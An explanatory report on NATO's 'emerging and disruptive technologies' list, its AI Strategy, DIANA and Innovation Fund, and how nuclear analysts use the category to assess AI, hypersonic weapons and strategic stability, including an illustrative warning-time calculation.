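# NATO's "emerging and disruptive technologies" category and the analysis of AI and nuclear stability

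## How NATO drew up its list of technologies, 2010 to 2023

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, uses the term "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for the technology areas it prioritises because they may greatly change defence and security. The list has had nine areas since 2022. The current nine, which date from a 2023 revision, are artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic systems, space, novel materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications networks. The areas vary widely. Hypersonic systems are mostly missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, while novel materials and manufacturing covers everything from graphene to 3D printing.

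NATO made the list to organise its own research and military planning. Analysts of nuclear risk later used it to study whether a technology makes nuclear war more or less likely, a question that has its own vocabulary.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms in peacetime. Crisis stability holds when neither side thinks it would do better by firing first than by waiting. Arms-race stability holds when neither side thinks it must build more or different weapons to stay as safe as it was. One can fail without the other. For example, a state that builds more warheads in response to a rival's new missile defences may feel secure enough to wait in a crisis, but still have contributed to an arms race.

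Crisis stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can escape retaliation by attacking first, so each gains little from doing so. Neither side needs to fire early for fear of losing its weapons on the ground. A technology that makes submarines or mobile launchers easier to find weakens this stability. It can do so even before it works well, because a government that fears for its forces may put them on higher alert or build more of them.

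Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. A state that loses its NC3 may be unable to launch a second strike even if all its missiles survive, and a false alarm in the system could lead it to launch when no attack has taken place.

### From a passing mention to a roadmap

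NATO sets out its purpose and main tasks in a document called the Strategic Concept, which it rewrites roughly once a decade. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) found a single passing reference to emerging technologies in the 2010 version. The alliance was to keep up with their effects on security, and military planners were to take the possible threats into account. The document named no technology and made no recommendation about NATO's own innovation. According to the paper, NATO specialists were already following the subject, but mainly with weaker, irregular opponents in mind. Rivalry with Russia and China brought it to ministers' attention.

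On 1 October 2019, General André Lanata, who led the NATO command responsible for military adaptation, hosted a discussion of disruptive technologies for the alliance's main political and military committees, NATO reported at the time. Defence ministers approved a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies that month, and heads of state and government agreed to it in London in December. NATO's public topic page *Innovation and technology*, which includes a dated history of the policy, lists the roadmap's seven areas as data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space.

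Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said the roadmap would structure NATO's work and let member states consider what the technologies meant for deterrence and defence, military capabilities, legal and ethical norms, and arms control. His statement appears in *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020), a forecast from NATO's research body, the Science and Technology Organization (STO). He also discussed arms control in a speech that October. According to NATO, he named four tasks for it, one of which was to consider new rules and standards for emerging technologies, "including advanced missile technology".

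NATO's current summary of the roadmap mentions deterrence and defence, and capability development, but not arms control. The summary offers these only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone dropped the idea. Still, someone who read only NATO's own history of the roadmap would not learn that arms control was ever part of its purpose.

### Who chose the seven areas

For their article, Herzog and Kunertova interviewed senior NATO officials in Brussels in March 2023. One official said that the STO had taken no part in drafting the roadmap. Herzog and Kunertova call this paradoxical, since the STO's job is to advise NATO on technology, and they conclude that the discussions lacked real technical expertise. They connect this with the inclusion of data, space and autonomy on the list, which are not technologies as such.

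The claim about the STO rests on that one interview, but the STO's own account is compatible with it. Reding and Eaton explain that they first selected the areas most likely to disrupt NATO and its members, in consultation with NATO staff, and that this selection "was later consolidated" with the list the ministers had approved. This suggests that the two lists had separate origins, though it does not establish who was present when officials drafted the second.

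Herzog and Kunertova's objection to counting data, space and autonomy as technologies is their own judgement, but it is hard to disagree with. Space is a place, data is what software works on, and autonomy is a property that a machine can have to varying degrees. AI also overlaps with data and autonomy, because modern AI systems learn from data and provide much of the autonomy in new weapons. But Herzog and Kunertova also offer a more forgiving explanation for the loose categories, which is that the roadmap was NATO's first attempt to treat technologies as things to develop, after previously only assessing them and defending against them. They add that nearly half of the STO's studies over the previous decade had dealt with subjects that now carried the EDT label, so NATO was in part renaming existing work.

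Reding and Eaton anticipated some of this criticism. They concede that other groupings are possible and that a technology may develop quite differently from its group as a whole. They write that all such lists are "simplifications", but that this one "has proven useful for our purposes". Those purposes were to focus NATO's research and help staff plan future forces.

Their more substantive argument for keeping the areas together is that most disruption will come from combinations. Cheap sensors collect data, AI interprets it, and autonomous machines act on it, all faster than an opponent can respond. Someone who studied each area alone would miss this. But of the six combinations Reding and Eaton single out as especially influential, none joins AI directly to hypersonic weapons. The one that includes hypersonic weapons links them with space technology and new materials. Their argument therefore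 supports several smaller clusters better than it supports one list of everything.

### The 2021 strategy and the changes to the list

In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", which NATO still describes as its overarching strategy on EDTs. The strategy kept the seven areas. "Foster" means helping member states develop and adopt dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. "Protect" means defending against hostile uses of EDTs and keeping rivals from interfering with the allies' technology and companies. This includes export controls and what Herzog and Kunertova call soft regulatory norms. In NATO's public description, both halves concern the alliance's advantage over its rivals. The stated aims do not include limits that NATO and its rivals might accept together, which are the usual subject of arms control.

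Few people at NATO knew the subject well. One official told Herzog and Kunertova that preparing and carrying out the strategy became a collective learning exercise for about a quarter of NATO's personnel. In June 2022, leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept. Unlike in 2010, the allies described EDTs as a key arena of global competition and promised to invest more in them. NATO also used the list to frame new programmes, including an AI Strategy, the start-up accelerator DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund.

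The list changed twice. By NATO's account, defence ministers added "novel materials and manufacturing" and "energy and propulsion" in February 2022, which made nine areas. The STO had already included materials as an eighth area in its 2020 forecast. Its next forecast, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023), instead attributes both additions to the Madrid summit of June 2022. Most likely, ministers acted first and leaders then confirmed the decision, as in 2019, but neither source makes this explicit.

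In February 2023 ministers added next-generation communications networks and removed data, so the total stayed at nine. NATO said it removed data because it had been "sufficiently mainstreamed" into its other work. *Science and technology trends* (2025), a report from the British conference centre Wilton Park, gives a slightly different reason, that people had come to see data as mature. NATO still calls data a key enabler for all the other areas. An area's place on the list therefore shows where NATO wants a separate policy effort, but it is a poor guide to how much the technology matters in war and an even worse one to how dangerous it is.

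### What "disruptive" measures

The ministers appear to have published no definitions with their list, and the ones in circulation are the STO's. Reding and Eaton call a technology *emerging* if they expect it to mature between 2020 and 2040 and it is either not yet widely used or still unclear in its effects on the alliance. They call a technology *disruptive* if they expect it to have a major or even revolutionary effect on NATO's defence, security or internal workings in the same period. Technologies are *convergent* if people combine them in a new way to produce a disruptive effect.

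The phrase "emerging and disruptive" tends to obscure that a technology can be one without being the other. Hypersonic research, for instance, is about seventy years old. Reding and Eaton therefore sorted the areas by when their effects would arrive. They classed data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics as mainly disruptive, with large effects already under way or due within five to ten years. They classed quantum technologies, biotechnology and materials as emergent, with effects ten to twenty years away.

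To rate the size of the effect, the STO used a scale of performance. A gain of 10 to 50 per cent counts as moderate and one of 50 to 100 per cent as high. Anything above 100 per cent is revolutionary, as is the ability to do something that people had thought impractical or impossible. "Performance" can mean speed, range, accuracy, lethality, survivability, cost or any other defining feature of a military capability. A radar that sees 60 per cent farther than its predecessor would thus rate as high, and one that sees three times as far as revolutionary. Reding and Eaton themselves call the method somewhat subjective and imprecise. They applied it to subdivisions of each area, with these results for the seven areas of the 2019 roadmap:

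| Area | Revolutionary | High | Moderate | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Advanced analytics; decision making | Communications; sensors | – | 2025–2030 |
| AI | Advanced algorithms; applied AI | Human-machine symbiosis | – | 2030–2035 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous systems; human-machine teaming | Autonomous behaviour; countermeasures | – | 2025–2030 |
| Space | – | Sensors | Platforms; operations | 2025–2035 |
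| Hypersonics | – | Platforms and propulsion; countermeasures | – | 2025–2030 |
| Quantum | Information science | Communication; precision navigation | Sensors | 2025–2040 |
| Biotechnology | – | Human augmentation; medical countermeasures; synthetic biology | Bioinformatics | 2025–2030 |

AI outranks hypersonic weapons on this scale, but it is hypersonic weapons that Reding and Eaton describe as "particularly strategically disruptive", partly because they shorten the time available to detect and assess an attack. The rating does not account for this effect on NC3. The mismatch is greater for quantum sensors, which were rated "moderate", the lowest of the three grades, although the text raises the possibility that ultra-sensitive sensors of this general kind could make the oceans transparent. Several nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines for their second strike, so if the sensors worked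 as described, they could damage strategic stability more than most of the technologies rated revolutionary.

The scale also has no negative values. Greater survivability and greater lethality both count as improvements, as they are for a planner who wants better forces, but they can have opposite effects on stability. Weapons that can survive an attack make it safer for their owner to wait, while weapons that destroy a rival's arsenal more reliably make waiting more dangerous for the rival. The scale suits the STO's purpose, which was to assess military operations, but it is a mistake to read "revolutionary" as a measure of nuclear danger.

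### The STO's later forecasts

The 2023 forecast kept the scale. Reding and colleagues drew their ratings mostly from the earlier edition and a survey of the STO's network of experts. They also scored each technology against eight broad capabilities. One of these, command and control, includes nuclear planning alongside tasks such as coordinating with civilian organisations. They adopted an earlier NATO list of "instability situations", which includes weapons of mass destruction, but the term there means events that might require the alliance to use force, a much wider idea than stability between nuclear rivals.

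Reding and colleagues call the seven areas of 2019 "canonical", but their forecast goes beyond the official list and covers ten areas. It came out in March 2023, a month after ministers had revised that list. The ten areas still include data, as well as electronics and electromagnetics, but communications networks do not have a chapter.

The next forecast, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, still uses the term EDT, but its public volume is organized around six broad trends, such as competition between states, the race for AI and quantum superiority, and declining public trust. AI and quantum technologies share a chapter, even though the organization describes them as fundamentally very different. The new arrangement leaves more room for questions about stability. The organization reports expert doubts that traditional crisis communication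 can cope with the growing use of AI, and it argues that established ideas of deterrence and escalation must adapt, but it does not give a rating for either point. A second volume, with recommendations for NATO's leaders, is classified.

NATO as a whole has kept the nine areas but renamed its topic page. Earlier in 2026 the page was still titled "Emerging and disruptive technologies". By 9 November the title was "Innovation and technology adoption", and by 30 November it was "Innovation and technology". Both November versions list nine priority areas and present "Foster and Protect" as the governing strategy. Between the two dates, one subheading gained the term "EDTs", changing from NATO's "strategic approach to innovation" to its "strategic approach to EDTs and innovation".

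## From list to programmes, 2021 to 2026: the AI Strategy, DIANA and the Innovation Fund

After "Foster and Protect" set a general direction, NATO began to write separate policies for the areas on its list. Space already had a policy from 2019. NATO started with AI and data in October 2021, then produced plans or strategies for autonomy, quantum technologies and biotechnology between 2022 and 2024, and for communications networks in June 2026. Its published timeline has no entry for a strategy on hypersonic systems, materials or energy, although NATO describes its work as covering every area.

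### The AI Strategy of 2021

In the summary that NATO published, the AI Strategy has four aims. The allies want to set an example of responsible development and use, to speed up the adoption of AI in ways that help their forces work together, to protect their own AI and their ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by states and other groups. They also commit themselves and NATO to six principles, which cover all types of AI application at every stage from development to use:

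- Lawfulness: developers and users must follow national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and it must be clear which humans answer for the system.
- Explainability and traceability: people must be able to understand the system to an appropriate degree, and reviewers must be able to check the methods, sources and procedures behind it.
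- Reliability: developers must define what the system is for, and test its safety, security and robustness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: the system must work as intended, and its operators must be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage it or switch it off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the system and its data.

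If developers built software to pick out tanks in satellite images, the reliability principle would require them to test it for that job. A commander who also wanted it to find missile launchers would need new tests. The governability principle would require a way to switch the software off if it began to mark buses as tanks. It is less clear how well operators must understand the software, because the summary calls for an "appropriate" level of understanding without defining the word. It uses the same word for human judgement and for the interaction between people and machines.

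"Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," said David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 2021. He wanted test centres co-located with universities, where allies could check military AI against common standards.

In October 2022 defence ministers also endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. The board's main planned product is a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2022) describes it as a process standard, so it would govern how a team builds and checks a system rather than set a score the system must reach. NATO bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but national governments can choose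 whether to adopt it. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

The board first met in February 2023 to start work on the standard. NATO's timeline runs to July 2026 and includes events as small as the launch of a web portal, but it does not record a finished standard, though one may exist.

### The 2024 revision

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. It keeps the six principles and, with minor rewording, the four aims. The most prominent addition is generative AI, and the allies say it is vital to use such technologies "as soon as possible" where applicable. The published text also covers AI-enabled disinformation, a possible shortage of good public data for training models, and the energy use of large models.

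The revision sets out nine desired outcomes. One is a shared system for testing and evaluating AI, which would carry forward van Weel's idea by using DIANA's test centres. Another is measurable steps to build AI into allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which sets members' capability targets. The last is a set of measures to deal with "convergence" between AI and other EDTs. This brings the STO's argument about combinations into policy, but the published text names no specific combinations or measures.

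### What the two texts say about nuclear weapons

Neither published text mentions nuclear weapons, NC3 or arms control. The 2021 summary uses "escalate" once, in a warning that AI will "escalate the speed of the threats we face". The 2024 text does not discuss escalation. It comes closest to arms control in a promise to use NATO's convening power to influence international norms, and in a reference to the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". This is presumably the March 2024 resolution, which explicitly covers only non-military AI.

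The absence of NC3 is limited evidence, because the public has seen only summaries of the strategy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted this about the 2021 version, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) made the same point about that year's revision. NATO also has a separate body for nuclear policy, the Nuclear Planning Group, and might not want to discuss NC3 in a public paper on AI.

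The principles apply to all types of AI, so in theory they should apply to early-warning software. But they would not guarantee human control over nuclear use. They require "clear human responsibility", and a person can be responsible for a system that acts without their approval.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 begins with a warning about a "pronounced and persistent erosion of strategic stability", but then discusses the ambitions of authoritarian states and does not mention nuclear weapons. NATO's response includes faster decisions and wider use of AI. Someone who used the term in its nuclear sense would want to ask whether faster decisions make a crisis safer.

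### How DIANA works

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) looks for useful technology in companies with little experience of selling to the military. NATO leaders agreed to launch it in June 2021, and it ran its first competitions two years later.

NATO DIANA says its process starts with a public call, usually in June, that sets out several military problems. Any company that meets the rules on ownership and location can propose a solution, but universities and non-profit groups cannot. The technology must have reached at least level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means that it works in a laboratory. Evaluators score a short proposal on technical merit, then a longer one that also covers military relevance and commercial prospects. The remaining companies then present their ideas to a panel.

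Winners receive €100,000 and join a six-month programme. They get mentoring, introductions to investors and military users, and access to test centres where they can check their product against users' needs. A few then win a second competition to enter the "Mission Track", which provides up to €300,000 more to demonstrate the product and find a buyer. The companies do not give up any shares in return for the grants.

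DIANA's first cohort, announced in late 2023, had 44 companies from 19 countries, chosen from about 1,300 proposals. They worked on undersea sensing, energy resilience and secure information sharing. None of the work was classified, and companies could leave whenever they wanted. DIANA's managing director, Deeph Chana, told reporters, "It's not a weapons program," and added that the projects should help make conflict less likely (Sprenger, 2023, *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech*).

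Undersea sensing shows how hard it is to know in advance whether a project will affect nuclear stability. Interest grew after the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipeline in 2022, and better sensors could protect pipelines and cables. But NATO's quantum strategy lists better submarine detection among the desired uses of quantum technology, and that could put second-strike forces at risk. DIANA's published selection criteria cover feasibility, novelty, military impact and commercial viability, but not effects on nuclear stability.

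DIANA chose 72 companies for its 2025 cohort from over 2,600 proposals, and 14 of them went on to the second stage (NATO DIANA, 2025). For 2026 it chose 150 companies from over 3,600 proposals, and 15 went on (NATO DIANA, 2026). The intake doubled but the number going on barely increased, so the share of companies reaching the second stage fell from about one in five to one in ten.

In December 2025 NATO counted 16 accelerator sites, which host the companies, and more than 200 test centres. It called the network "expanding", although it had announced 23 accelerator sites in March 2024. NATO reported that the network also had more than 600 mentors by February 2026.

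DIANA spent €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million in 2023, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). The alliance's auditors approved the accounts but told DIANA to comply fully with NATO's financial rules when managing the money it gives to companies. They also found that the first version of the accounts included about €10 million in loan proceeds, although DIANA had received none that year, and DIANA corrected the error.

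The Quantum Insider's *NATO DIANA Announces Six New Challenges* (2026) lists the themes of the latest annual call, in June 2026: human survivability, autonomy for uncrewed systems, sensing and data processing for intelligence, resilience in contested environments, logistics, and scalable countermeasures for air defence. The winners will start in January 2027. Neither these themes nor the ten for the 2026 cohort include hypersonic weapons, which suit large missile manufacturers better than start-ups. DIANA's methods fit only some of the areas on the official list, which includes both AI and hypersonic systems.

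### The Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in young companies, whereas DIANA gives grants. It can also invest in other venture funds. Like other venture capital funds, it relies on a few successes to make up for many failures. Its investors are 24 governments, which have committed €1 billion over 15 years. As limited partners, they supply the money but leave the choice of investments to a professional team, which the fund appointed in the summer of 2023.

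Participation in the Innovation Fund is voluntary. Seventeen allies signed up to develop it in October 2021, and the number reached 22 by the Madrid summit of June 2022. Finland and Sweden followed when they joined NATO. Eight allies have not joined, including the United States, Canada and France, so the fund is mostly a European project. It is small compared with the spending gap it might help to close. Herzog and Kunertova write that the United States spends several times as much on emerging technology each year as all of Europe.

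The fund's first direct investments, in 2024, covered several areas on NATO's list. They went to ARX Robotics, a German maker of uncrewed ground vehicles, and to three British companies: Fractile, which designs AI chips; iCOMAT, which makes lightweight composite parts; and Space Forge, which plans to manufacture materials in orbit.

### From studying technologies to buying them

NATO's recent programmes are mainly about getting new technologies into service, whereas the 2019 roadmap and the STO's forecasts were mainly about what those technologies might do. At the summit in The Hague in June 2025, leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which armed forces should adopt new technological products within 24 months at most, and governments should buy faster, commit resources and accept more risk. NATO offers shared objectives, advice and common approval standards, but each government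 still does its own buying.

In July 2026, at the Ankara summit, leaders added the NATO Innovation Scale-Up Package, which is meant to help new suppliers produce in large numbers. NATO published a list of the capabilities its members need, so that companies know what to make. It called on private investors to fund defence and set up the "NATO Engine", which helps companies find space in existing factories, especially civilian ones. At the same summit, the allies announced more than $40 billion for counter-drone systems over five years. By comparison, DIANA's grants to its 2026 cohort total roughly €20 million.

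DIANA changed in the same direction in 2026, when it began to run faster competitions for products that are nearly ready, with no accelerator programme. The first, the *Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge*, was open to AI software at readiness level 7 or above, roughly a working prototype tested in realistic conditions. The software must work with platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled system that the alliance's operational command already uses. Successful companies can receive contracts for prototypes and production without another competition.

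DIANA chose ten companies in July. NATO lists "targeting support" among the aims, alongside simulation and wargaming. Such software is much closer to the use of force than the mobile energy storage that Chana gave as an example in 2023, though it is not itself a weapon.

### Can NATO set norms for AI?

Herzog and Kunertova found that experts in Brussels expected investment by NATO members to steer military technology towards democratic values and human rights. On this argument, accidents and unethical uses would become more likely if authoritarian states led instead. Van Weel likewise hoped that 30 countries with common standards could shape the industry, and perhaps later global standards.

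NATO cannot enforce its principles on its members. The 2021 summary calls them a "baseline" and notes that some allies already have their own. The certification standard is voluntary for governments, and the published documents describe no penalty for an ally that ignores the principles.

A defender of NATO's approach can reply that standards often work through purchasing. A company that wants to sell to many allies has good reason to build one product that satisfies all of them, and forces that fight together need compatible equipment. The 2026 Digital Strategy partly supports this reply, because its requirements are advice for national governments only until a country joins the shared networks that NATO uses for consultation and operations, when they become mandatory.

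This lever is weak for the AI principles, however. The Digital Strategy calls for NATO to accelerate the use of AI "with consideration for" the principles, whereas in 2021 the allies had promised to act "in accordance with" them. DIANA's published criteria for the Maven competition cover technical merit, maturity, integration, military impact and commercial prospects, but not the principles. NATO may check compliance with them later, for example when it decides whether to admit the software to its networks. But if the principles were already shaping procurement, they would probably appear in the criteria for a military AI competition that NATO itself runs.

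The principles might also reassure companies and engineers who are reluctant to do military work. Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in October 2022 not to weaponise their products, and Herzog and Kunertova report that the pledge led NATO officials to think about the alliance's reputation in the private sector. The rise in applications to DIANA shows that many start-ups are willing to work with NATO, but grants, access to buyers and the war in Ukraine could explain the rise just as well as ethical principles.

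NATO is therefore likely to have the most influence over technical standards, where allies need their systems to connect. It has much less power to make governments use AI with restraint. None of these standards binds Russia or China, which would have to agree to any limit on AI in nuclear forces.

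## Nuclear analysts take up the category, 2019 to 2025

Researchers outside NATO borrowed the term "emerging and disruptive technologies" to study whether these technologies make nuclear war more likely, a question that NATO's own programmes mostly left aside. The main studies that use the term cover five or six technologies each. Unlike NATO's list of nine areas, they include cyber operations and leave out biotechnology, new materials and energy. The researchers also disagreed about method. Some looked at the technologies together, some sorted them by how they affect nuclear forces, and some concentrated on AI.

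### Technologies taken together

The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank, began its *Nuclear and New Technologies* project in 2020. The ELN reasoned that many people had studied how each technology might affect nuclear decisions, but few had asked what would happen when several arrived at once.

The project started with a review of 75 English-language sources by researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (2021) describes a pilot workshop that the European Leadership Network held in January 2021. Twenty former senior officials, including NATO secretaries general and military commanders, worked through a worst-case scenario based on an AI-assisted analysis of technology trends. They expected more uncertainty, less time to decide and some new opportunities. They also thought leaders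 understood the technologies poorly, and they strongly wanted to keep a human in the loop.

The ELN concluded that the exercise had "validated assumptions" about the effects of complexity, which is too strong. Experienced people's reactions to a worst case can show which parts of it would trouble a leader, but they are little evidence of how likely that case is.

Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, took a more systematic approach. They followed a leader through five decisions in a conventional war that escalates:

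- whether to send nuclear signals, for example by raising the alert level
- whether to be the first to use a nuclear weapon, in a limited way
- how to respond to an enemy's limited use
- whether to widen the nuclear attacks
- whether to start an all-out nuclear war

At each point they asked how the technologies would change the context of the decision, meaning what the leader knows, how much time the leader has to deliberate and how firmly the leader controls the forces. They then asked the same about the choices, meaning the benefits, escalation risks and practical difficulty of each option. They picked six technologies they expected to matter between 2025 and 2030: AI and data analytics, AI-enabled cyber operations, space systems, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology.

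Their main finding is that the same combination of technologies can favour escalation at one point and restraint at another. Suppose a state has AI that finds targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons that disrupt the enemy's defences. Before anyone has used a nuclear weapon, this combination could tempt the state's leader to strike early. After an enemy's limited nuclear attack, it could let the same leader choose a smaller and more precise response. Defences can also encourage either restraint or escalation. A dense missile shield might deter an attack with a few warheads, but an attacker who refuses to back down would have to consider a larger one.

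Combinations can also fail during a war. Some cyber weapons work only once, and fighting destroys satellites and sensors. Losing one part can make the rest useless, as when the sensors still work but the software that interprets their data does not.

Durkalec and colleagues write that every hypothesis about disruptive effects "generates a counter-hypothesis". This is honest, but their framework allows for almost any outcome and assigns no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to worry more about hypersonic missiles or AI. They add that political, cultural and military considerations will probably matter more than technology. The framework is most useful as a checklist, because planners who use it have to specify which decision a technology is supposed to affect.

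Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, turned the ELN's work into advice that a nuclear-armed state can follow without waiting for its rivals. The advice consists of "guardrails" (measures such as training, best practices for commanders and unilateral pledges) and a "self-assessment" (a list of open-ended questions officials can use to look for risks in their own systems).

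Their framework also covers six technologies, but it leaves out hypersonic weapons and lists deepfakes separately. Durkalec and colleagues had named hypersonic missiles among the technologies that shorten decision times. The results of a study of combined effects depend on which technologies it includes, and the ELN changed its selection between 2022 and 2024.

The next proposal, in *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025), was for governments to build "digital twins" to simulate decision-making in nuclear crises. Digital twins are virtual models that exchange data continuously with the thing they represent, and engineers and manufacturers were the first to use them. A government could replay the Cuban Missile Crisis, change one variable, such as the accuracy of the intelligence, and see whether the crisis escalates differently. Experts tested an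 early prototype between October 2024 and February 2025.

Pogrebna and colleagues explain that evidence on nuclear crises is scarce and that scholars disagree about how to classify the cases. A jet engine can supply its digital twin with new measurements every second, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide data in this way, so the simulated leaders will behave largely as the programmers assume. The results could still expose a weak procedure, but they would not be evidence of how a real leader would act. Pogrebna and colleagues also warn that states could use the models to plan for fighting a nuclear war, and that rivals might then suspect them of preparing a pre-emptive strike.

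### Technologies sorted by how they act

Other analysts started from the ways a technology can affect stability. Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, organised a 2021 primer for European policymakers in this way. Krause et al. (2025) give two reasons for preferring this approach. The first is that researchers have long studied how technology affects stability, so they can apply established theory to new weapons. The second is that the approach keeps attention on the strategic level, where arms control and leaders' beliefs matter as well as hardware.

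The most detailed study of this kind is *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. It criticises the debate about EDTs and nuclear weapons as "often both alarmist and unspecific". It reports that in several closed sessions, senior US officials could not name one Chinese military AI programme that was contributing to their concerns about stability.

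They nevertheless find that a technology can create real dangers in three ways: by helping a state carry out a disarming first strike, by disrupting an enemy's command and control, or by protecting a state's own ability to retaliate. Even protection can be destabilising, because if a state builds better missile defences, its rival may fear that it plans to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survive. Ellison and colleagues call this "an old debate packaged in the language of emerging and disruptive technologies".

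They chose five technologies, three of them partly because NATO lists them. They then asked 25 experts to score each technology's impact on stability from 1 to 5 across eight military tasks. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose 4 or 5.

| Task | Hypersonic weapons | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
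| Surprise attack | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
| Disrupting enemy targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Deception | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 42 |
| Hiding forces | 4 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| Missile defence | 20 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 19 |

Hypersonic weapons and AI have almost opposite profiles. The experts associated hypersonic weapons with striking first, and AI with corrupting what the enemy knows and handing over launch authority. On this evidence, an analyst learns very little about either technology from knowing that both are "disruptive".

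The exact percentages are less reliable, because one person's answer can move a result by four or five points. The figures for hypersonic weapons are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 answers. But values such as 5, 62 and 81 per cent are impossible with 25 answers and would fit 21, so some experts probably skipped questions. The survey also measured the size of an effect but not its direction, a weakness it shares with the STO's scale. An expert who gave AI a 5 for hiding forces might have meant that it would help hide missiles or help find them.

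### AI on its own

In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) concludes that cautious use of AI in NC3 could improve intelligence collection and give leaders a better picture of events, because AI can automate routine work and analyse large amounts of data. Saltini also concludes that using AI in NC3 brings significant risks.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also included "nuclear-related" weapon systems. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (October 2025), AI offers speed and precision but adds uncertainty that could weaken deterrence and make inadvertent nuclear use more likely. SIPRI also found that states generally support human control over nuclear decisions but have not agreed on how to define or implement it.

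The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, interviewed about 30 experts in nuclear security and new technology. NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* shows that the questions concerned "AI and other emerging technologies", so NTI focused on AI without treating it entirely separately from the other technologies. The interviewers also asked how the technologies could help prevent nuclear use. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on these interviews to analyse both risks and opportunities. The work grew out of discussions among NTI's science and technology advisers about whether fast commercial innovation could undermine a modernisation of nuclear forces that mainly replaces Cold War weapons.

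The lack of an agreed definition of human control matters because a person in the loop may have only unreliable information to act on. The Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, built long before modern AI, illustrates the problem. Ellison and colleagues quote one of its designers, Valery Yarynych, on how it worked. After an official had switched it on in a crisis, the system looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person would have been in the loop but would have had little to go on beyond the machine's conclusion.

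The former officials at the European Leadership Network (ELN) workshop wanted to keep a human in the loop, but that alone is a weak safeguard. A person can correct a machine only if they have independent information, enough time and a willingness to doubt the machine. A February 2026 ELN report by Pogrebna and Paul supports this point, finding that human judgement and AI can interact in ways that reinforce risk.

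### An illustrative example: warning time

A simple calculation shows how two technologies from NATO's list can affect the same decision. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A missile flies at a constant 1.7 kilometres per second, about five times the speed of sound, and the defenders first detect it 500 kilometres from its target. The time until impact is

500 km ÷ 1.7 km/s ≈ 294 seconds ≈ 4.9 minutes.

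If the staff need four minutes to assess whether the attack is real, the leader has 0.9 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the leader has 3.9 minutes. The table adds a case in which the defenders detect the missile at twice the distance.

| Case | Detection distance | Time until impact | Assessment | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection, no AI | 1,000 km | 9.8 min | 4 min | 5.8 min |
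| Late detection, no AI | 500 km | 4.9 min | 4 min | 0.9 min |
| Late detection, with AI | 500 km | 4.9 min | 1 min | 3.9 min |

Late detection cuts the available time by 4.9 minutes, of which AI recovers three. Hypersonic glide vehicles could plausibly cause late detection, because they fly lower than ballistic missiles and stay below the horizon of ground radars for longer. They can also be much faster than the missile in the example. At twice its speed, the time until impact falls to about 2.5 minutes, which is too short to complete a four-minute assessment.

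Analysts disagree about how late the detection would be. Ellison and colleagues cite a modelling study by Cameron Tracy and David Wright, who concluded that existing satellites can detect hypersonic missiles and could probably track gliders through most of their flight. Sceptics reply that tracking would be much harder in practice, especially with several missiles at once. If Tracy and Wright are right, a country with good satellites would lose less time than the example suggests.

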